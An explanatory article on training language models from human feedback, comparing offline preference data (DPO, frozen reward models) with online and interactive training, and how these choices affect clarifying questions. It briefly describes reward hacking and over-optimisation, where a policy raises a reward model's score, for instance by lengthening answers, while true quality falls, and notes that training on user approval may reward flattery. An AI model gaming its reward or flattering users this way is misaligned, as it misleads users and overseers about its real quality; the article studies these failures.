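# Training language models on fixed human preference data versus training them in interaction with users

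## What do "offline" and "interactive" mean in training on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of the text it produces. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluently, to make its answers more helpful and less often harmful. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and the makers of Claude, Gemini and Llama adopted versions of it.

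The judgments come mostly from annotators, whom a company pays to compare answers and mark the better one. The request being answered usually came from somebody else. End users, who bring their own needs to the finished assistant and live with the result, normally have no part in this. A smaller line of research trains models in conversation, where a simulated or real user replies to what the model has written and the exchange continues. Researchers often call the first kind of training offline and the second online or interactive, but they use these words in contradictory ways. Understanding why requires knowing how RLHF works.

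### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Developers start with a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer requests. To teach it to do so, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts this stage of the InstructGPT recipe at about 10,000 examples.

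The fine-tuned model then writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. Records of these choices are called preference data. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow*, people find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one accurately. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a careful label even when every response is wrong. Training also discards much of the annotator's opinion. For example, Anthropic's early labelling interface recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which response won.

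Annotators cannot read every response that a model will produce in training, so developers build a reward model, which gives any response a score. They take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

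P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, r(x, A) is the score of response A, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not measure how much the answer helped anyone.

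Developers fit the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

The formula is convenient but fits human preferences only loosely. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that it was first used to model games between players who each face many opponents, whereas most prompt-response pairs are compared with only a few others. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's text, adds that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have several dimensions that a single number can't represent separately.

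Reinforcement learning comes last. In this stage the language model acts as the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability in a given context. It receives a prompt and writes a new response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) raises the probability of responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

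J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the policy being trained, and π₀ for a frozen copy of the model it started from. The prompt x comes from a fixed collection, y is the response π generates to it, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses π now generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π₀'s. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely generated. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

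A toy case illustrates the effect of β. A prompt has only two possible responses, with scores 2 and 1, and the starting model gives each half the time. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the first. With the penalty, Dong and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. The first response then appears 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

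Guo and Xiong (2024), in an online guide to these methods, give the main reasons for using this penalty. It limits reward hacking, in which a policy optimised hard against an imperfect reward model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. It also preserves some variety in the responses and makes training more stable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model, because developers apply its loss directly to stored pairs of responses. Developers no longer train assistants with either method alone. According to Lambert, in 2026 they train leading models in many rounds and combine preference training with large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

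### What can be stored and what can be live

Training on human feedback requires responses and judgments of them, and in a conversation it also involves the user's replies. Developers can collect each of these before training begins or produce it during training. Much of the confusion over "offline" comes from failing to distinguish between the three.

Stored responses often come from a different model altogether; many open projects, Dong and colleagues observe, tuned their models on text from stronger proprietary ones. Live responses come from the policy as it currently stands, and researchers call them on-policy data. (The usage is loose. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data say "on-policy" of anything from the current family of models.)

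Judgments are stored when annotators made all their choices before training, and live when someone assesses new responses during training. A frozen reward model falls in between because it scores new responses, but all its information about people's preferences comes from their earlier choices about other responses.

The user's next message depends on the model's response. In a stored conversation, the user was answering an earlier model's replies, so the stored messages may no longer make sense once the policy writes a different reply. Only a person or a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation, can answer the new reply.

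| Procedure | Responses | Judgments | User's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Stored | Stored | None |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | Live | Fresh scores from a model fitted to stored choices | None |
| RLHF with repeated labelling | Live, renewed in rounds | Live, renewed in rounds | None during reinforcement learning |
| Static-context training | Live | Usually fresh scores from a frozen model | None; earlier messages come from storage |
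| Training with a user simulator | Live | Usually scores from a model, for a reply or a whole conversation | Live, from a language model |
| Training on live users | Live | Live, from users' choices, ratings or reactions | Live, from a person |

Repeated labelling keeps the human judgments up to date as the policy changes. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, as Guo and Xiong describe it, the team trained the best policy it could and had people compare new responses from it. The team then added these comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and trained a new policy from the original starting point. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same loop with one new prompt and one new pair of responses per round. Because updating a large model takes a lot of computation, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback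 with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a large batch of comparisons between updates. Frequent labelling may also reduce the need to penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. Guo and Xiong report a penalty coefficient of about 0.02 for InstructGPT, whose comparisons came mostly from the starting model, and 0.001 for Claude, where people seem to have labelled far more often. The two projects differed in many other ways, so these figures don't prove the connection.

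The row for repeated labelling leaves out the interaction that can occur while the data are collected. In Anthropic's interface, the annotator held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies. When annotators choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply, so they react to what the model said. That reaction does not carry over into training. Lambert explains that developers commonly unroll a long conversation into separate prompts, each made of the messages up to some point, and train the model to complete each one.

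Static-context training is reinforcement learning in which the model writes a new reply to a stored conversation, a scorer rates that reply, and the episode ends before any user can answer. RLHF on a frozen reward model is also static-context training when the prompts are stretches of stored conversation rather than single requests.

In interactive training, the conversation continues from the model's new reply. The user may be simulated. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained one assistant against a role-play simulator (an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user) and another against a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. They then had 283 people converse with pairs of assistants, side by side, for at least five turns. The user can also be a real person. Chat services already show people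 two answers and ask which is better, though Lambert cautions that some companies use the choices only to compare models, not to train them.

### The dispute over "online" and "offline"

Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition of "online" and "offline". They call training online when feedback on the model's responses arrives in real time, and they count a reward model's output as feedback from the environment. By this definition, ordinary RLHF is online, because the policy writes a response and receives its score at once, and DPO in its usual form is offline. They add that the same algorithm can be either, since DPO becomes online if an evaluator ranks new responses as the model writes them.

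Their survey also reports the opposite view, from the guide by Guo and Xiong, who call PPO with a fixed reward model "on-policy but offline" because the responses are new but nobody consults human preference again once training has begun. This view has merit, because a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is reliable for responses of that sort, and training moves the policy away from them. Guo and Xiong point to an experiment in which a large "gold" model replaced the human judge. As the policy drifted, the reward model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores for the same responses began to fall. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. New judgments of the policy's responses during training would have exposed it.

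However, the guide applies its definition inconsistently. It first defines training as online if the source of preferences "or its approximator" remains available during training, and a frozen reward model is surely an approximator. It classes online DPO as fully online for this reason. Later it omits the approximator and counts training as online only if it uses the source itself. That does make RLHF with a frozen reward model offline, but it would also call into question the classification of online DPO. Dong and colleagues (Xiong is also a co-author) likewise define offline learning by the loss of access to the source of preferences. Yet in their own "online iterative" recipe, a model fitted to open datasets, rather than a person, labels the new responses during training, because human labelling is too expensive.

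Other writers distinguish offline from online training differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by how the training data arise, classifies RLHF as online, and defines the environment as the set of possible input texts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes RLHF as an inherently online problem that developers handle offline in practice, because the ideal of having a person judge every response is too expensive. The meaning of "interactive" also varies. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to models that work with databases and software tools, and describes InstructGPT's reward model as a user simulator. This stretches the term considerably, because a reward model returns only a number and the policy has no way to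 get clarification.

Both camps have the facts right, but they define "online" differently. Gao and colleagues look at whether scores arrive during training, while Guo and Xiong look at whether those scores still come from people. A description that specifies which parts of the process happen during training would satisfy both. Neither definition covers the last column of the table, so a procedure can count as fully online even if no user ever answers the model.

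### How sampling can be online while the user is absent

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment changes in response, and the agent must act again in the changed environment. Sun applies this to a language model, where each action is a token and the environment changes when that token is added to the text so far. Because this rule is known exactly, a computer can produce any number of new responses without consulting anyone, so on-policy sampling takes only computing time.

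That rule no longer applies after the last token of the response, because what happens next depends on a person. Standard RLHF stops there. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a "bandit environment", named after the slot machine. The environment presents a customer's prompt, takes one response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. Lambert writes that the next prompt comes from the dataset and that the model's response has no influence on it.

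Preference data don't show what happened after a response, although even the textbook form of offline learning uses that information. In Sun's definition, an offline agent learns from a log in which each entry holds a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. A log of real conversations would therefore include what the user said next, whereas a preference pair holds only a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which is better.

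Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to a landlord about a broken heater. One response is a polished letter that assumes the landlord has not yet heard of the problem. The other asks whether the tenant has complained before. An annotator comparing the two may well prefer the letter because it looks finished. If the conversation had continued, though, the tenant might have explained that the landlord had ignored three earlier messages, and the letter would have been the wrong one. Reinforcement learning that ends with the reply does not reward the question for the information it would have brought out.

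The annotator might, however, have foreseen all this and chosen the question. Annotators judging a single reply can consider what they expect it to lead to, and a reward model can learn these forecasts from their judgments. For a translation or a short factual question, there may be little to forecast, since most of an answer's value is visible in the answer. Forecasting matters more when the user's needs emerge over several turns, when a mistake shows only after the user has acted on it, or when users change what they ask for in response to what they get. Training with a real or simulated user replaces the forecast with an actual reaction, but a simulated user may react unrealistically, and training on a real user's approval may reward flattery. The user's absence from RLHF is therefore not in itself a defect, and whether and when it matters is a separate question.

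## How much is lost when responses and judgments are collected in advance?

Training on stored data can limit a model even when an exchange ends after one reply. A developer who collects all the data in advance gives up new responses from the model as it improves and new human judgments of those responses. Judgments cost more than responses, so developers need to know which of the two improves the model more.

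### How DPO learns without new samples

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. In the notation used earlier, this is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy, and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set out the steps that remove it. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the score in terms of the policy:

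r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. DPO then puts the policy under training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it until it predicts the annotators' choices. For a pair in which the annotator preferred A to B, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

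All four probabilities are of stored responses, so a computer can calculate them from the two models without generating any text. The policy also serves as the reward model. In the earlier example, where two responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 once the policy gives A 73% of the time.

Real prompts have far more than two possible responses, but the loss depends only on the stored pair. Suppose that A and B each start with a probability of 10%, and that training takes A down to 5% and B down to 1%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 because A is now five times as likely as B. But the 14 percentage points of probability that A and B lost have moved to responses that nobody judged, which may be better than A or much worse than B.

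For this reason *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the stored responses cover the possible answers poorly. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a model that had to produce audio settings in a strict format. DPO with a weak penalty for drift broke the format. Online training penalised each malformed output as soon as the model produced it, and kept the format intact every time, even with no drift penalty.

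### Why a frozen reward model becomes less reliable

Ordinary RLHF avoids this blind spot because the reward model scores the policy's current responses. But as the policy drifts, its scores can keep rising while quality falls, as happened in the gold-model experiment. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Early in training, most of the improvement is real, but later the policy increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates.

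Even a small bias in the reward model can steer a policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model on everyday chat requests with a reward model that favoured long answers. The answers grew longer during training, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which version to keep. That version did much better on chat benchmarks, but its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 47% to 35%.

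*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between DPO, which learns from real human judgments of responses that the policy may no longer write, and RLHF, which learns from the policy's current responses but uses a model to predict how people would judge them. Collecting new human judgments of current responses would remove both weaknesses.

### What new human judgments add

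Before it built InstructGPT, OpenAI compared offline and online training in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four texts. In the offline version, they judged only text from the starting model. In the online version, they also judged new text from the model as it trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times.

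Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, but the figure in their results table is 64%. For news articles, the table gives 65%. The style tasks showed no such gap. With 5,000 labels each, the two policies tied on cheerfulness and split 52 to 48 on descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model needs very little data to learn a style.

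Even the lower figures are uncertain. On Reddit posts, an online policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the advantage of continued labelling.

Continued labelling also did not correct the labellers' own habits. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because they could check copied sentences quickly. Online labelling moved so fast that a careless labeller's choices could enter training before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect judgments in batches, by labelling some responses, training a policy, and then labelling the new policy's responses.

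Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic repeatedly collected labels for Claude. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) cite that work as evidence that periodic updating is better than labelling once. They add that more frequent updates increase the benefit but also the cost of training new models.

A method developed at Google DeepMind adjusts the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The team also projects, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving in data at a million comparisons.

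Fresh labels account for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also chooses which responses to compare by estimating where its reward model is uncertain, and it includes a small correction that prevents the collapse seen in earlier online methods. The labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human choices, rather than directly from people. The same model also judged the final results. If it scored some kinds of responses higher than people would, a policy that learned to produce them would have looked successful.

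### Why new samples help even when the judgments are old

Training on new samples helps in most experiments, even though information theory gives reason to expect no benefit. Most online training relies on a frozen reward model, and in a controlled comparison that model has learned from exactly the same stored choices as DPO. By the data-processing inequality, passing data through a model cannot add information to it.

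Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made the most thorough attempt to find out why. They used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, and relabelled every pair with a large "gold" model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained the offline policy directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge new responses as the policy generated them. Both policies used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, so the main difference was where the responses came from.

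The gold model then compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, but at the same distance from the starting model, the online policies generally beat the baseline more often. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with a larger advantage for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The comparison controls for distance from the starting model but not for the extra computation that online training uses.

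Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. One was that online training might simply expose the policy to a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. Except on the chat data, this policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the timing seems to matter. A policy apparently learns most from pairs that resemble what it would write at that moment. The match need not be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

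Poor data might also have been the cause, because mediocre models had written many of the stored responses. The team therefore built a dataset from the much better responses of a finished online policy. Offline training on these improved the starting model only slightly. Stored pairs helped more when at least one response in each came from the starting model, contrary to the intuition that a model should learn from the best examples available.

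A loss that only imitates the winning response still left a gap between offline and online training on most of the datasets. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as training online, so coverage may be the main explanation here. Scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

A policy can be used to classify which of two responses is better by picking the one that has gained probability relative to the other since training began. Offline policies identified the better response in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, while online policies stayed just below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to the quality of what they wrote. Both kinds of training lowered the probability of the winning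 responses, as in the example of A and B, but offline training lowered it more sharply.

He and colleagues found a similar split on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. As DPO moved the policy away from the starting model, the policy kept getting better at predicting human choices it had not trained on, but its win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With GRPO, the reward score and win rate rose together throughout. But while both policies remained close to the starting model, DPO had the higher win rate for the same amount of drift. This conflicts with the general advantage that Tang and colleagues found for online training, and it suggests that direct human judgments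 are more useful than a reward model's predictions as long as the policy stays close to the starting model.

### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) dispute that new samples are valuable in themselves. They prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy under idealised conditions, chiefly that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences. Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, however, departed from the theory. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons as an offline DPO policy, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, and trained online policies on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online policies. The reward model could even improve a policy already trained with DPO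 on those same comparisons.

Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a walker must know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. DPO has to find a good policy directly, among a much larger set of candidates. On this account, sampling helps turn a good reward model into a good policy but adds no information about people's preferences.

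If this account is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the task to two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. Next they replaced the usual judgments with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. To judge by this standard, a model would have to know the reference, and it could then write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

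Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries seems to require less capacity than writing them. Nearly tripling the training data by adding new prompts barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help only by making the search easier.

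The two main tests are less decisive than they look. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. The ROUGE-L result might show only that a reward model gives useless guidance when it has failed to learn the standard. Both results fit the more modest claim that online training helps when the reward model has learned something the policy has not.

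Zhang, Zhou and Cai improved offline training without generating any new responses. They trained a separate preference model on the stored comparisons and used it to estimate how likely each choice was. The policy then learned partly from these probabilities instead of treating every choice as certain. In a controlled test with a gold model as judge, the average win rate was 63.3% for ordinary DPO, 68.0% for the new method, and 72.7% for DPO with three rounds of fresh samples. Better use of the old judgments thus closed about half of the gap. The remaining difference of nearly five points most likely comes from fresh sampling, although their abstract describes the new method as comparable to the iterative one.

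When preference labels were flipped at random in another test, a policy trained with DPO could memorise them, while a reward model of the same size could not. This may be one reason a separate reward model generalises better, since it is less able to learn chance patterns in a particular dataset.

To measure how recent the sampled responses need to be, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes responses to match the copy in training. The same reward model labelled the offline and online responses, so neither method had better information about preferences. Averaged over two AI judges, online DPO scored 56.6% higher than offline DPO on one chat benchmark and 45.6% higher on another. Updating every five or ten training steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, updating only every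 100 steps did not reduce accuracy, which was 58.9% on one test, compared with 58.7% for fully online DPO and 53.7% for offline DPO.

### When a live judge makes training worse

If the benefit depends on the judge, an unreliable judge should reverse it. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this by flipping some of the stored judgments. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, which made the labels nearly random, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The iterative policy got worse with every round because each round trained it on new pairs labelled by a preference model that had learned from the flipped labels.

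Offline training also did better than online training in a less artificial case, reported by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) in *CROCO*. They tuned EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, on its own responses. For the offline version, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them once, and the best was paired with a clearly weaker one. On a set of Danish language tests, where the untuned model scored 65.0, offline training added about 0.6 points, and the gain lasted. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more.

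Zhang, Basirat and Elliott attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy adapts to the reward model's biases. The explanation is plausible because the reward model had learned its preferences only from English comparisons, but comparing scores cannot confirm it. The online version also drew only 16 responses per prompt, so it had fewer to choose its pairs from. The authors call the result suggestive because it rests on one online method and one language.

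The offline policy in this experiment learned from responses sampled from its own starting model, so its data were on-policy when training began. Training EuroLLM on a different model's responses instead produced smaller gains, and often none. *CROCO* therefore agrees with Tang and colleagues that responses should come from the model in training or something close to it. They disagree about whether to keep collecting new responses during training, and that may depend on how far the policy has to move. A gain of 0.6 points suggests that the policy moved only a little and that the first batch of samples never became badly outdated.

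A developer with a fixed set of human judgments therefore has good reason to sample new responses when the task requires long answers, the stored responses came from another model, or the policy must change a lot. This holds only if the reward model can score the new responses reliably. For a simple change of style, or when the reward model's reliability is in doubt, a single batch of the model's own responses may work as well or better. If the reward model is unreliable, sampling more responses won't fix it, but collecting new human judgments might.

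These conclusions rest mostly on experiments with models of 11 billion parameters or fewer, and the judges were often models too. In every experiment, no user responded to the model's replies during training, so the results can't show what a model might learn from those responses.

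## What changes when the user's next message depends on the model?

A clarifying question doesn't itself give the user what they asked for, but their answer may determine whether the final result is right. Whether training encourages such questions depends on what it maximises.

### The two objectives

Static-context training treats each reply as a one-step choice, which researchers call a contextual bandit. If s is the conversation so far, y is the model's reply and D is the collection of stored conversations, the objective is

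J_static(π) = E[ r(s, y) ], where s comes from D and y from π(· | s)

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, note that s is often a stored conversation cut just before its last reply.

In interactive training, a conversation has H turns. The user's message at turn t is x_t, the model's reply is y_t, and s_t is everything up to and including x_t. The objective is

J_interactive(π) = E[ R(x₁, y₁, …, x_H, y_H, z) ], where y_t comes from π(· | s_t) and x_{t+1} from U(· | s_t, y_t, z)

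U represents the user as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next message. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a transition function because it determines how the situation changes after each action. R is the reward for the whole conversation, and z is the user's intent. Developers usually subtract the penalty for drifting from the starting model from both objectives. If H = 1, the user never replies and the two objectives have the same form.

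The model never observes z. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, for instance, the simulator and the judges that assign the reward both receive a summary of the user's goal, while the assistant receives only the messages. It has to infer the goal from them, and its replies affect how much it can infer. Hidden intent makes users' replies look random to the model. Two people who want different things may send the same first message and then answer the same question differently.

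The collection D stays the same whatever the model does. For the tenant with the broken heater, a stored conversation might show another assistant asking about earlier complaints and the tenant answering that the landlord has ignored three. Training on that conversation can teach the model to write the right letter once it has this answer, but not to ask the question.

### What a clarifying question is worth

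All the numbers in this example are invented. The tenant's request is equally likely to mean a first notice to the landlord or a final warning after several ignored complaints. A suitable letter scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores 0. If the model writes a letter at once, its average score is 0.5. If it first asks whether the tenant has complained before, the average rises to 0.9 rather than 1, because some tenants answer vaguely. Subtracting 0.1 for the tenant's extra effort leaves 0.8, so asking first scores higher under the interactive objective.

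Asking is better only if fewer than 80% of tenants want a first notice. At 80%, writing one immediately would also be worth 0.8, and above that share, asking would take more effort than it saved.

Now suppose that annotators compare the letter with the question without seeing what follows. Half of them read the request in the way that fits the letter, and they choose the letter because it is finished and the question seems needless. The other half read the request the other way, so the letter doesn't suit it, but one in ten of them still chooses the letter because it looks complete. The letter therefore wins 55% of the comparisons.

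A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the letter 0.2 higher than the question. Training magnifies this lead. If the starting model writes the letter and asks the question equally often, and β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the training objective writes the letter at once 88% of the time. Its average value to tenants is about 0.54, compared with an achievable 0.8.

Some real labelling instructions make this outcome more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts removes some of the cases where a clarifying question would help most. The paper also acknowledges that labellers may have misjudged what users meant, since they had not written the prompts.

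*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) provides some direct evidence from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses judged by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred responses and 18.4% of rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question, so it doesn't show that the judge rejected useful ones. But the longer a model trained on this data with DPO, the less its clarifying questions coincided with those of human helpers. Models trained on human judgments also became less likely to ask questions or acknowledge what the user had said.

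*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on factual questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When answering the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this gap to the rewards used in training, but they did not compare models trained with different rewards. The models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, so the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than it looks. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

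Newer models often do ask clarifying questions, and some ask too many. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score whole conversations in much the same way as the tenant example. A simulated user has one of several equally likely meanings in mind, and the model may ask up to five questions. The model scores 1 for identifying the meaning, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for faults such as asking again once the meaning is clear. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 identified the meaning about equally often, 80% and 79% of the time, but Scout averaged 2.1 turns and a score of 0.44, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and a score of 0.66. The size of this gap in scores depends on the chosen penalties, and Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious.

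The same experiments illustrate the user's role as the transition function. When the simulated user gave contradictory answers instead of cooperative ones, Qwen 3.5 Flash's score fell from 0.57 to 0.40, although the model had not changed.

### Can stored labels reward the question?

In the tenant example, the choices are misleading because the annotators judged one message in isolation. A fixed dataset of better-informed choices could solve this without any interaction during training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, label responses according to what happens later in a simulated conversation.

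They used short factual questions to which several annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a particular simulated user wanted. For each candidate clarifying question, a simulator wrote every user's reply and another model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer was scored by the share of users it satisfied without any clarification. Ties went to the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions. They turned these scores into preference pairs and trained on them with ordinary DPO, so the model did not interact even with simulated users during training.

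With these labels, asking the tenant a question beats writing the letter immediately by 90% to 50%. But the method considers the user's effort only when the options tie. If 85% of tenants wanted a first notice, it would still favour asking, by 90% to 85%, even though the effort would reduce the question's value to 0.8.

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how well their answers matched the ones users wanted, using F1 scores from 0 to 100. The models scored between 32.8 and 36.5 when trained on the look-ahead labels, and between 28.3 and 30.9 when a conventional reward model ranked the same candidate questions for training. Looking ahead may not explain the whole difference, because the look-ahead labels also used the known correct answers, which the conventional reward model did not have.

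All of these models asked a question every time. When the team trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between asking and answering, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random while asking equally often. The models therefore learned much more from the labels about what to ask than about when to ask. The method also allows only one clarifying question, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer exchanges to future work.

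Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove a more general result for conversations of any length. Their result uses Q^π(s, y), the average total reward from situation s onward if the model gives reply y and then continues with its current policy π. If a new policy's replies have an average Q^π at least as high as the old policy's in every situation, the new policy earns at least as much average total reward over the whole conversation.

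This holds because the developer can switch policies one reply at a time. By assumption, using the new policy for the first reply and the old one afterwards cannot reduce the expected total. Using the new policy for the second reply as well cannot reduce it either, and so on to the end. A developer can therefore improve behaviour over many turns with a one-step method, provided the reward for each reply accurately predicts the rest of the conversation.

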